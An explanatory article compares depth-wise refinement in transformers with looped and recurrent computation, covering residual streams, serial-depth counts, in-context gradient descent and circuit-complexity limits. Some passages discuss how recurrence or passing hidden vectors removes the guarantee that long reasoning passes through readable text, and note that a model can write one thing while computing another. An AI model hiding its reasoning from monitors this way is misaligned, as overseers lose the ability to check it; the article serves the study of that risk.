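# Iterative refinement across transformer layers, compared with recurrent computation

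## How a transformer computes, and where computation can repeat

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It passes text through a stack of layers and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Each layer adds to the model's working state rather than replacing it, so researchers often describe a single run through the stack as a series of revisions, in which early layers produce a rough estimate and later layers improve it. The strong version of this idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer moves the state a little towards a better prediction rather than computing something new.

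A stack of layers partly resembles a recurrent network, an older design that applies the same rule repeatedly to its own result. But a transformer's layers all have different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and there are a limited number of them. How far the resemblance goes is a question for theory and measurement, and it also matters for safety. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. The question became public in September 2026, when press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each word. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out that Astra's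 written reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They say the cause is unclear but think a deeper architecture may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation stays within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### From text to prediction

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model then keeps one vector for each token position throughout the computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, which is now a common term.

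A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part (also called the MLP). Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It then compares the current position's query q with the key k_j at each position j, up to and including the current one, and returns a weighted average of the values at these positions. The weight on position j is exp(q·k_j) divided by the sum of the same expression over these positions, so the weights add up to one. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

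A normalization step before each part rescales the vector to a standard size. The version in *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. One run from embedding to prediction is called a forward pass.

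van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, condense all this into one line:

h(l) = h(l−1) + F_l(h(l−1))

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, h(0) is the embedding, and F_l stands for the attention and feed-forward parts of layer l together. The term that F_l contributes is the layer's update. (F_l also takes in the streams at earlier positions, which the short notation leaves out.) Putting each line into the next gives the final state as a sum:

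h(L) = h(0) + F_1(h(0)) + F_2(h(1)) + … + F_L(h(L−1))

The textbook calls the one-line equation a recurrence, and mathematically it is one, because each state defines the next. It differs from a recurrent network because the small l on the F means that each layer has its own function, while a recurrent network applies the same F at every step.

### A sum whose terms depend on one another

Every update in the sum after the first depends on the earlier ones, because each layer takes as its input the total of everything before it. Suppose h(0) = 1, the first layer returns its input unchanged, and the second returns the square of its input. The first update is 1, which brings the state to 2, and the second is 4, which brings it to 6. Subtracting the first update from the final state gives 5, but running the model without the first layer gives 2, because the second layer then squares 1 instead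 of 2.

Later layers can also cancel earlier updates. Elhage and colleagues observed that information stays in the residual stream until some layer removes it, and found hints that certain neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention part) remove it by writing the negative of what the stream already holds.

The same paper says that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and that phrase has had a long career. Linearity would be very useful if it held for the whole model. One could add a vector in the middle of the stack and know what would come out at the top. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what exactly the stream is supposed to be linear in. His answer is that a late state is a linear function of the outputs of all the earlier attention and feed-forward parts, each with a weight of one, and of little else. (The sum printed in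 the note omits the embedding, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Suppose a researcher tries to steer a model by adding a vector v to the stream after layer q. Every layer above q now receives a different input and returns a different update, so the later state is not the old sum plus v, or even plus some simple function of v. Hewitt attributes this mostly to normalization and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part, and less to attention, which also draws on other positions. He adds that even a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its final state is a weighted sum of layer outputs in which the last output has a weight of one and the others have a weight of zero. Every layered network therefore has this property, so we can't learn much about transformers from it.

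The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Elhage and colleagues were describing how layers connect to the stream, through one matrix going in and another coming out. They worked mostly with toy models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, and they set normalization aside for simplicity. Hewitt finds most of the nonlinearity in the feed-forward parts and normalization, so their phrase fits the models they studied better than it fits a full-sized one. In a full-sized model, one can still measure after a run how much each layer added, but it takes an experiment to find out what would have happened with a layer missing or changed. Hewitt grants that adding vectors often works surprisingly well in practice, and objects only to treating the architecture as the reason to expect it.

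### The grid of positions and layers

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell holds the residual stream at one position after one layer. A cell depends on the cell directly below it and, through attention, on the cells to the left in that lower row. It doesn't depend on other cells in its own row or on any row above. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) draws the same picture, with information flowing upward and to the right.

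A state can therefore draw on earlier positions only as the layers below it have processed them. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states formally that computing position t at layer l can reach a state at position t′ and layer l′ only if t′ is smaller than t and l′ is smaller than l. Even when the model has finished processing an earlier word, the bottom layers at the next word start from a partly processed version of it.

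Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give an example of this in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. A user tells the model that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. Work by Lepori and colleagues suggests that the shallow layers represent a mixture of the two senses of "bank", and that the model settles on the river sense only in deeper layers. If it does so at layer six, layers one to five cannot use that result at any later word. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, discussed footwear for a river bank and then told the user that this bank very likely had a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make this kind of mistake much less often, but the same constraint still applies to them.

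The restriction makes training fast. When the whole text is known in advance, the model can fill an entire row at once, for all positions, and only the layers have to be computed in order. Generation loses this gain because the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the architecture for not letting lower layers use the high-level states of earlier positions, even though those states already exist during generation.

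During generation, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, layer by layer, in the key-value cache. The cache carries information from token to token, as a recurrent memory does, but it only saves work. Deleting it and running the same text through the model again would reproduce the same states, apart from rounding. The cache also grows with the text and keeps its old entries, whereas a recurrent network overwrites a state of fixed size. Wang and colleagues call the cache's contents "depth-frozen" because only layers above the one that produced a state can use it. The output of the top layer does not enter the cache.

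### Four ways to repeat a computation

Writers use "recurrent" and "iterative" for several different arrangements, which Mozer and colleagues warn are easy to mistake for equivalents. The table shows the four that matter here.

| Arrangement | What the model reuses | What it carries forward | Who fixes the number of steps | Can a person read the intermediate result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive layers (depth-wise refinement) | Nothing; each layer has its own weights | The residual stream at each position | The designers, before training | Not directly |
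| Looped transformer (recurrent depth) | One block of layers | The residual stream at each position | The operator or a stopping rule, at run time | Not directly |
| Recurrence over time | One update rule, at every token | A hidden state, usually of fixed size | The length of the text | Not directly |
| Written tokens (chain of thought) | The whole model | The token just written, and the cache | The model, by when it stops writing, up to a limit | Yes, as text |

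"Not directly" is a necessary qualifier because researchers can use tools to decode a guess from an intermediate vector. The model does not use that guess in its own computation.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents Huginn, the best-described looped model. Two ordinary layers process the input, a block of four layers runs as many times as required, and two final layers produce the prediction. The block starts from a random vector. On every loop it receives its own last result together with the output of the first two layers, so the input remains available however many times the block runs. Training used a random number of loops, averaging about 32, to make the model usable at many settings. At run time, a user can choose the number of loops or let the model stop looping on a given token once another loop hardly changes its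 prediction.

Recurrence over time follows the formula s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), which Mozer and colleagues use for any system with a changing state. The same function f computes each new state from the previous state and the new input. A classical recurrent network must therefore process its training text one token at a time, which is the main reason transformers displaced it. A looped transformer does not have this limitation, because each loop can still process all positions at once.

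A model that reasons in written tokens applies all of its weights again for each new token, so over a long answer this method reuses weights more thoroughly than the other three. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which compares several of these methods, marks chain of thought as having no weight sharing, but that is right only within one forward pass. Unlike looping, chain of thought also adds to the text that the model has to keep in view as the reasoning grows, as the paper's comparison also shows.

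Real designs mix these forms of repetition. Huginn can start a new token from the last state of the previous token instead of a random vector, in which case it both loops in depth and carries a state over time. Wang and colleagues feed the top-layer vector back into the bottom of the stack along with the written token. By the definitions used here, this is recurrence over time with the entire transformer as the update rule.

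### Counting the longest dependent path

One way to compare the arrangements is to count the steps that must run in sequence. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the count goes up by one each time a layer or recurrent update has to use an earlier result.

In a transformer with 32 layers, the longest chain of sequential steps is 32, however long the text is. Each step moves information up one layer. It can also carry information to any later token, but information can't reach a later token without moving up a layer. Oncescu and colleagues note that any pair of positions interacts at most once per layer. If a quantity changes with every token, such as the position of a piece on a board, each updated value must therefore be computed at least one layer above the previous one. Fan and colleagues conclude that a transformer can update such a state only as many times as it has layers. This limit applies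 to step-by-step updating. Some problems allow a shortcut that computes the final value from all the inputs together, and theorists have partly worked out which ones do.

A single-layer recurrent network processing 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 updates, each of which depends on the one before. With 32 such layers, the longest path of dependent updates has 1,031 steps, because it passes through 1,000 positions and moves up 31 layers, in any order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the general result that the longest path grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens.

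With eight loops, Huginn's count is 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36. With its usual 32 loops, the count is 132, more than the 96 layers of GPT-3, using eight layers' worth of weights. Looping doesn't change the direction of the arrows, which all still go up, so the count still doesn't depend on the length of the text. Mozer and colleagues stress this point in arguing that looped models can't follow a changing state indefinitely. By this measure, Huginn with eight loops is comparable to a 36-layer transformer and far from the recurrent network. Sheffield and colleagues similarly say that a 60-layer stack run twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model.

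"Layer" is a loose unit, since a layer contains two parts and each part contains many additions and multiplications. A formal measure, opaque serial depth, counts elementary operations instead. The figure of 1,000 also assumes that each update has to wait for the previous one. Mamba, a popular modern recurrent design, normally carries its state from token to token, but Sheffield and colleagues note that a parallel calculation gives the same result with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This works because Mamba's update is linear in the old state. Two linear updates in a row make one linear update, so a computer can merge them in pairs, then merge the pairs, and combine 1,000 updates in about ten rounds. Nonlinear updates generally can't be merged this way.

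The figure of 36 has its own exception, because Geiping and colleagues let Huginn's loops share space in the key-value cache to save memory. If the cache has room for four entries per token, the fifth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. When the model then generates the next token, the first loop at the new position reads the fifth loop's results at the earlier positions. This passes a late result to an early stage, which the grid otherwise rules out. Each new token can now extend the path by four loops, or 16 layers, which adds up to about 16,000 steps over 1,000 generated tokens. Sheffield and colleagues therefore class this variant as one whose depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Sharing the cache did not lower Huginn's score on a test of conversation, so a developer might well adopt it just to save memory.

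### What writing tokens adds

Apart from the shared cache, the transformer counts so far are for a single forward pass over existing text. They change when the model generates text, because each new token depends on the top layer and its embedding enters at the bottom in the next pass. This is the only route from a high layer back to a low one in a standard transformer.

A transformer can perform more sequential steps than a single pass allows if it writes enough tokens before answering. If the 32-layer transformer reads its 1,000 tokens and then writes 100 tokens of reasoning, the path to the first token of the answer is up to 101 × 32 = 3,232 steps long, because each written token can depend on the previous one and adds up to 32 steps. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the path can exceed 32,000 steps, compared with 1,000 updates in the one-layer recurrent network.

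This route carries very little information, though. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) calculates that a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits. Its residual stream has 5,280 numbers, and at the common precision of 16 bits per number, a token can hold only as much as one of them. The rest of the state stays in the cache at the layer where it was computed or, in the case of the top layer, is lost. If three continuations are plausible, the model can pass on only the one it wrote. Mozer and colleagues find it wasteful for a model to spell out small inferences, such as which bank Fred drove to, just to make them available to its own lower layers.

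Wang and colleagues pass more information forward by sending the whole top-layer vector along with the token. They state that this does not add depth, which is on the order of T × L for T tokens and L layers with or without the vector. But it does reduce how much of the computation a person can inspect. The ordinary model guarantees that any chain of reasoning longer than 32 steps passes through readable text. Recurrence can remove that guarantee, and here the vector creates an unreadable path through all 3,232 steps. In either model, the text may not be a fair account of the reasoning, since a model can write one thing and compute another within the 32 steps between tokens.

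## Why residual layers might act as steps of refinement

Residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, came to language models from image recognition, where residual networks (ResNets) made them popular in 2015. Researchers had struggled to train networks of more than about 20 layers, but with residual connections they could train networks of over 1,000. This was hard to reconcile with the usual account of deep learning, in which each layer detects something more abstract than the layer below, such as edges, then shapes, then objects. Because a photograph is unlikely to contain 1,000 levels of abstraction, several groups suggested that many of the layers repeat the same kind of work.

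*Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) starts from the primate visual pathway. This pathway has only about half a dozen areas, but they contain feedback connections, and running a feedback loop several times is like passing through several layers. If all layers of a ResNet share their weights, the residual equation (old state plus update) exactly describes a recurrent network that receives its input once, at the start. The match is only approximate if the layers have separate weights.

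They conjectured that ordinary ResNets work well because they approximate such a recurrent computation. To test this, they trained ResNets with shared weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. These networks kept most of the accuracy with fewer weights. The steps were not quite identical, since performance generally suffered unless each step had its own normalization statistics. The result shows only that repetition is enough for this task, and a network that is free to use different layers may still use them for something other than repetition.

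### Successive estimates of the same features

An ordinary image ResNet has separate weights for each layer, and its layers are grouped into a few stages. The state keeps its size within a stage, and a projection changes the size between stages. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that the level of abstraction changes only at these projections. Within a stage, they suggested, the first layer makes a rough estimate of every feature and the later layers improve it. They call this unrolled iterative estimation.

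Formally, they require the estimates to be right on average. If a_k is the value of a feature after layer k, and A is the value it is converging to, then a_k − A must average zero over all images, for every layer in the stage. Each layer's update must therefore also average zero. They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer. The shrinking spread is the better evidence, because a layer that added random noise would also leave the average at zero.

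A transformer has no such stages, because its residual stream has the same width at every layer. Taken literally, the theory would treat the whole stack as one stage and the embedding as a rough estimate of the final state. The embedding of a word like "bank" can't be such an estimate, because it contains nothing about the rest of the sentence.

Greff and colleagues also found a case where plain addition worked badly. They placed different kinds of layers inside a small recurrent language model and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Ordinary layers scored 92.6 and residual layers 91.3, but layers with a learned gate that could shrink the old value scored about 79. They attributed the gap to the task, which they said required the model to replace some features outright. Transformers have no such gate, but Elhage and colleagues observed that a layer can erase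 something by adding its negative.

### Why an update should point against the gradient

Calling an update a refinement implies that it improves something. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made this precise. Let loss(h) be the error that the network would make if its final classifier were applied directly to the state h. The gradient of the loss at h is a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small update F,

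loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F · gradient

The dot product is negative when F points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient, and the update then lowers the loss. Applying the same approximation to every layer gives

loss(h(L)) ≈ loss(h(0)) + F_1 · g_0 + F_2 · g_1 + … + F_L · g_(L−1)

where g_l is the gradient at h(l). Training lowers the left side, so it favours updates that make the sum on the right as negative as possible. No layer computes a gradient during the forward pass. Training has merely shaped the layers so that their updates tend to point downhill.

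The approximation fails when updates are large. Suppose the state is a single number h and the loss is (2 − h)². At h = 0, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. For an update of 0.1, the approximation gives a loss of 3.6, close to the true loss of 3.61. An update of 5 also points downhill, but it overshoots the minimum at h = 2. The approximation gives an impossible loss of −16, while the true loss is 9.

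The argument has another gap even if the updates are small, because training lowers the whole sum and not each term. An early layer could write something that doesn't immediately help the prediction, or even harms it, if a later layer can use it to make a much better update. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect refinement overall, but some layers may only prepare information for later ones.

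Jastrzębski and colleagues then measured the cosine of the angle between update and gradient in four kinds of image ResNet. It was negative for every block (a residual layer in these networks) and more so in the higher blocks, at about −0.1 in the last blocks of a 110-layer network. That is far from chance, since two random directions in a state of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. But a cosine of −0.1 also means that only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the measurement doesn't explain the rest. Later work made similar measurements in language models.

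One of their networks had ten blocks with no change of size between them, which makes it the most like a transformer. Its first blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state, and removing the first one ruined the network's performance. The higher blocks made small updates, and removing most of them did little harm. The approximation therefore holds near the top of this network but not near the bottom, and the paper concludes that ResNets first build a representation and then refine it.

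If the top blocks all refine in the same way, it should be possible to run one of them again. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a trained network 20 more times. The state grew out of control unless they scaled the block's output down. With scaling, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of only about five images, and the average loss on the test set got worse.

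They also trained networks that shared their upper blocks from the start and, unlike Liao and Poggio, found that this generally worked badly. Giving each repetition its own normalization largely fixed the problem. The 110-layer network with shared blocks then had an error rate of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a 38-layer network with about as many weights and 6.13% for an unshared 110-layer network with three times as many. Both groups thus ended up with similar steps that needed some adjustment from one to the next.

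### A smooth path or many short ones

The residual equation also has the form of a standard method for solving differential equations. Such an equation gives the speed and direction of a moving state at every moment, and Euler's method follows the movement in short straight steps:

h(t + Δ) = h(t) + Δ · f(h(t), t)

A residual layer does the same if its update F_l equals Δ · f. The layers can have different weights because f can depend on t, but the weights should change gradually from one layer to the next.

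*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) includes a proof that helps show what extra depth would mean on this account. The proof concerns a stack of N layers, each of which multiplies the state by I + θ/N, where θ is the layer's matrix and I is the identity matrix. In a stack of 2N layers, two neighbours with matrices θ₁ and θ₂ together equal one layer of the shorter stack, with a matrix that is the average of θ₁ and θ₂ plus θ₂θ₁/(4N). The added term vanishes as N grows. If every θ is the number 1, a one-layer stack turns a state of 1 into 2, a two-layer stack turns it into 2.25 and a four-layer stack into 2.44, and the limit is about 2.72.

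Adding layers should therefore divide the same path into finer steps, with each extra layer helping less. Removing one layer should leave the state slightly behind on that path, and the gap should shrink as the network gets deeper. These predictions hold only if updates get smaller in deeper networks and neighbouring layers are similar. The architecture guarantees neither condition, but one way to test them is to measure how a language model's loss falls with depth.

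Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, interpreted the same equation very differently. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so a network of n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. They argued that these paths behave like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose outputs are pooled. Removing a block destroys half of the paths, but the others still work, so the error should grow smoothly as more blocks are removed. Adding a block doubles the number of paths, and the new block need not continue where the last one stopped.

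In a network of 54 blocks, over 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Yet Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the training gradient came from paths through only 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active at a time, so it used only short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, add that longer paths become more important during training.

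However, the paths are not really separate models. In the earlier two-layer example, where a state of 1 ended at 6, each of the four paths alone gives 1, so they add up to only 4. The total is 2 short because the second layer squares the sum of two paths, not each path separately. The split into paths is exact for the gradients that Veit and colleagues measured, but it is exact for the forward pass only if the layers are linear.

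Removing a layer should do little damage under both accounts, and under unrolled estimation, so that test can't decide between the two accounts. Replacing depth with width is a better test, because parallel functions can supply many short paths but can't take successive steps. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer ResNets with the same number of weights had rates of 6.61% and 6.37%. An eight-layer version with 23 parallel functions had a higher rate, 7.37%. For this task, a short sequence of steps was enough, but it could not be arbitrarily short.

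### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

The theory so far applies to any residual network, but attention makes a more specific kind of refinement possible. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed that a layer can do this by performing one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

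Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input x_i and a target y_i, and the vector at each position holds both. A linear model with weights W would predict W x_i. One step of gradient descent on its squared error, with step size η, changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

A forward pass can change the data but not the weights W. The updated weights W + ΔW make the same error on the target y_i as W makes on the target y_i − ΔW x_i. A layer can therefore subtract ΔW x_j from the target at every position j instead of updating the weights.

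Linear attention, which weights each value by the plain dot product of query and key, can compute this update exactly. If the key is x_i, the query is x_j and the value is the current error W x_i − y_i, then the weighted sum over i, multiplied by η/N, is −ΔW x_j.

The simplest case has one example, with x = 1 and y = 2, and a single weight w that starts at 0. With a step size of 0.5, each step adds half of the remaining error to w. The table also shows a query with x = 3, whose correct answer is 6. The model adds the updates to the query's vector with a negative sign and reverses the sign at the end.

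| Layers applied | Implied weight w | Error 2 − w | Example's vector (x, y) | Query's vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | (1, 0.25) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

The network doesn't store the number w anywhere, so we can only infer it from the predictions. All three layers perform the same operation, so applying one layer three times would give the same result. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that this makes transformers with shared weights natural to study. The error halves only because the step size suits the input. If the example had x = 3, each step would multiply the error by 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5, and the estimate would get worse with every layer.

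### What small trained models do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small linear-attention models on a stream of random regression problems. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.

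Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A layer applied twice matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step so that the next step makes faster progress. A model with five separate layers also matched GD++ once the researchers had fitted two numbers for each layer. However, the evidence for the five-layer model shows only that it behaves like GD++. Averaging its trained weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, although this had done no harm in the single-layer model.

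The construction also assumes that each input and its target already share one vector, whereas in text they would be separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model performed one step of gradient descent instead of two, apparently because it used its first layer to copy each target into the same vector as its input. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a construction for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, in which some layers likewise do preparatory work, gathering statistics before a repeated block performs the gradient steps.

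Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that gradient descent is too slow to explain what trained transformers do. They propose a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Their example, iterative Newton, improves an estimate M of the inverse of a matrix S computed from the inputs:

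M_new = 2M − M S M

In the example above, S is 1. If M starts at 0.5, the implied weight is 1 and its error is also 1. The next three steps reduce the error to 0.5, then 0.125, then 0.008. Three steps of gradient descent from the same point reduce it only to 0.125.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 20 inputs, fitted a separate readout to each layer, and found how many steps of Newton's method or gradient descent best matched each layer's predictions. Each layer between 3 and 9 advanced the predictions by about three Newton steps, and some layers advanced them by hundreds of gradient steps. The gap was clearest on data that varied much more in some directions than in others, where the transformer still matched 21 Newton steps but gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

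They also prove that k + 8 layers can perform k Newton steps, but this construction takes one step per layer, so it can't be how the trained model works. Another second-order method, BFGS, showed the same pattern, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They note that in later work a variant of gradient descent reached similar speed, which narrows the disagreement. Either way, the middle layers of these models steadily improve one estimate. An LSTM, a classical recurrent network, did not improve across its layers when trained on the same problems. It favoured recent examples, which fits its limited memory.

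### Objections from real language models

All of these transformers were trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a language model is trained on ordinary text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product. Showing that some weights perform gradient descent is much weaker than showing that training on text produces such weights.

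Shen and colleagues also object that the construction needs key and query matrices that are over 99.99% zeros, while those of the language model LLaMA-7B are not. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices matter, and many matrices without zeros have the same product. The stronger objection concerns the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in ten different ways. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every layered version, because each example in a language model can draw only on earlier ones, which alone can make order matter.

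Dai and colleagues make the bolder claim that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning of the language model itself, not just of a small linear model implied by its activity. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison with untrained networks as a control. Although untrained networks can't learn from examples, they scored at least as high as trained ones on four of five datasets on a measure of how the attention outputs change. On a measure of attention weights, trained models scored clearly higher on two of the five.

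Deutch and colleagues also point out that in fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on gradients from the layers above it, whereas in a forward pass a layer receives information only from below. They therefore tested a version of fine-tuning in which each layer improves its own prediction of the next token without any signal from above. Average similarity on the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. This result counts against Dai and colleagues' claim but not against the findings on small regression models, which did not depend on gradients from higher layers.

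Models for tables of data fall between the regression models and language models. They are in practical use, and their developers train them specifically to predict from examples supplied as input, so the objection about training on text does not apply. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six of these models and found that many of their layers do overlapping work. A single layer they trained to run repeatedly performed about as well as a six-layer model with five times as many weights. For this kind of task, at least, repeated refinement can replace most of what separate layers contribute.

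## What a fixed number of layers can compute, and what recurrence adds

A repeated layer can sometimes replace separate ones, but recurrence might also let a model solve problems that no fixed stack of layers can. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, partly answers whether it can. Its results depend on how many steps must run in sequence and what each step can do. They hold whether the layers refine one estimate or each compute something new.

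### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists compare neural networks with circuits. A circuit is a set of connected gates, each of which takes some zeros and ones and returns a zero or a one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one per length. A single algorithm must generate all the circuits, since otherwise a family could have answers built in to problems that no computer can solve. Their size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

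The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve with the same depth at every length, using threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. Suppose a light is off and four people may each press the switch once. The light ends up on if the number of presses is odd. Four gates can check whether that number is at least one, at most one, at least three and at most three. Two of these gates return 1 if the number is even, and three do if it is odd, so a fifth gate can give the answer by checking whether at least three of them returned 1. For 1,000 people, two layers are still enough, with 1,000 gates in the first.

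The class NC1 uses simpler gates, with at most two inputs each, but the depth of its circuits can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input therefore adds only a fixed number of layers. NC1 includes everything in TC0, because a logarithmically deep circuit of these simple gates can simulate a threshold gate.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. That is about enough bits for a number to identify any position in the text. For 1,000 tokens, it is a small multiple of ten bits.

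This limit exists because a fixed number of circuit layers can reproduce each transformer layer. A calculation on two ten-bit numbers has only about a million possible inputs, or n², so a circuit can store the answer to each. Attention also has to add up numbers from all n positions, but threshold gates can do this in fixed depth. The whole stack of transformer layers therefore needs only a fixed number of circuit layers. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel processing that makes transformers fast to train, and they expect any equally parallel design to have a similar limit.

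The result doesn't depend much on the exact precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to far more bits than anyone would use in practice. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which makes them even weaker in theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) collects results showing that a transformer of this kind can't even track the light switch over texts of unlimited length.

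### Five items that change places

A similar puzzle appears to lie outside TC0. Five cups stand in a row with a different ball under each, and the task is to work out where a given ball ends up from a text that lists which pairs of cups swap balls. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough. If cups 1 and 3 swap balls and then cups 3 and 5 do, the ball that started under cup 1 ends up under cup 5, but in the reverse order it ends up under cup 3.

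Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a puzzle of this kind to explain a theorem that Barrington published in 1989. It shows that combining rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1. The proof turns a circuit into a list of rearrangements. Consider an AND gate, which returns 1 only if its inputs a and b are both 1, and the following four moves:

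1. Swap cups 1 and 2 if a is 1.
2. Swap cups 2 and 3 if b is 1.
3. Swap cups 1 and 2 if a is 1.
4. Swap cups 2 and 3 if b is 1.

If only one input is 1, the same swap happens twice and every ball returns to its place. If both are 1, the balls rotate from cup 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The final arrangement therefore records the gate's output.

A larger circuit needs nested lists, where the rearrangement from one gate serves as a move for the next. With three or four items, the moves always cancel out after at most three levels, so the method stops working. With five items, suitable moves exist at every level. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth ten becomes a list of about a million moves, and a circuit whose depth is logarithmic in n becomes a list whose length is a power of n. If circuits of fixed depth could solve the five-item puzzle, they could solve everything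 in NC1, and the class of problems they solve would be the same as NC1.

Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but this was still unproven in late 2026, despite a run of AI proofs of old conjectures. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of proofs OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of them separates the two classes. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought separation concerning circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), also from November, still calls TC0 ≠ NC1 the standard conjecture.

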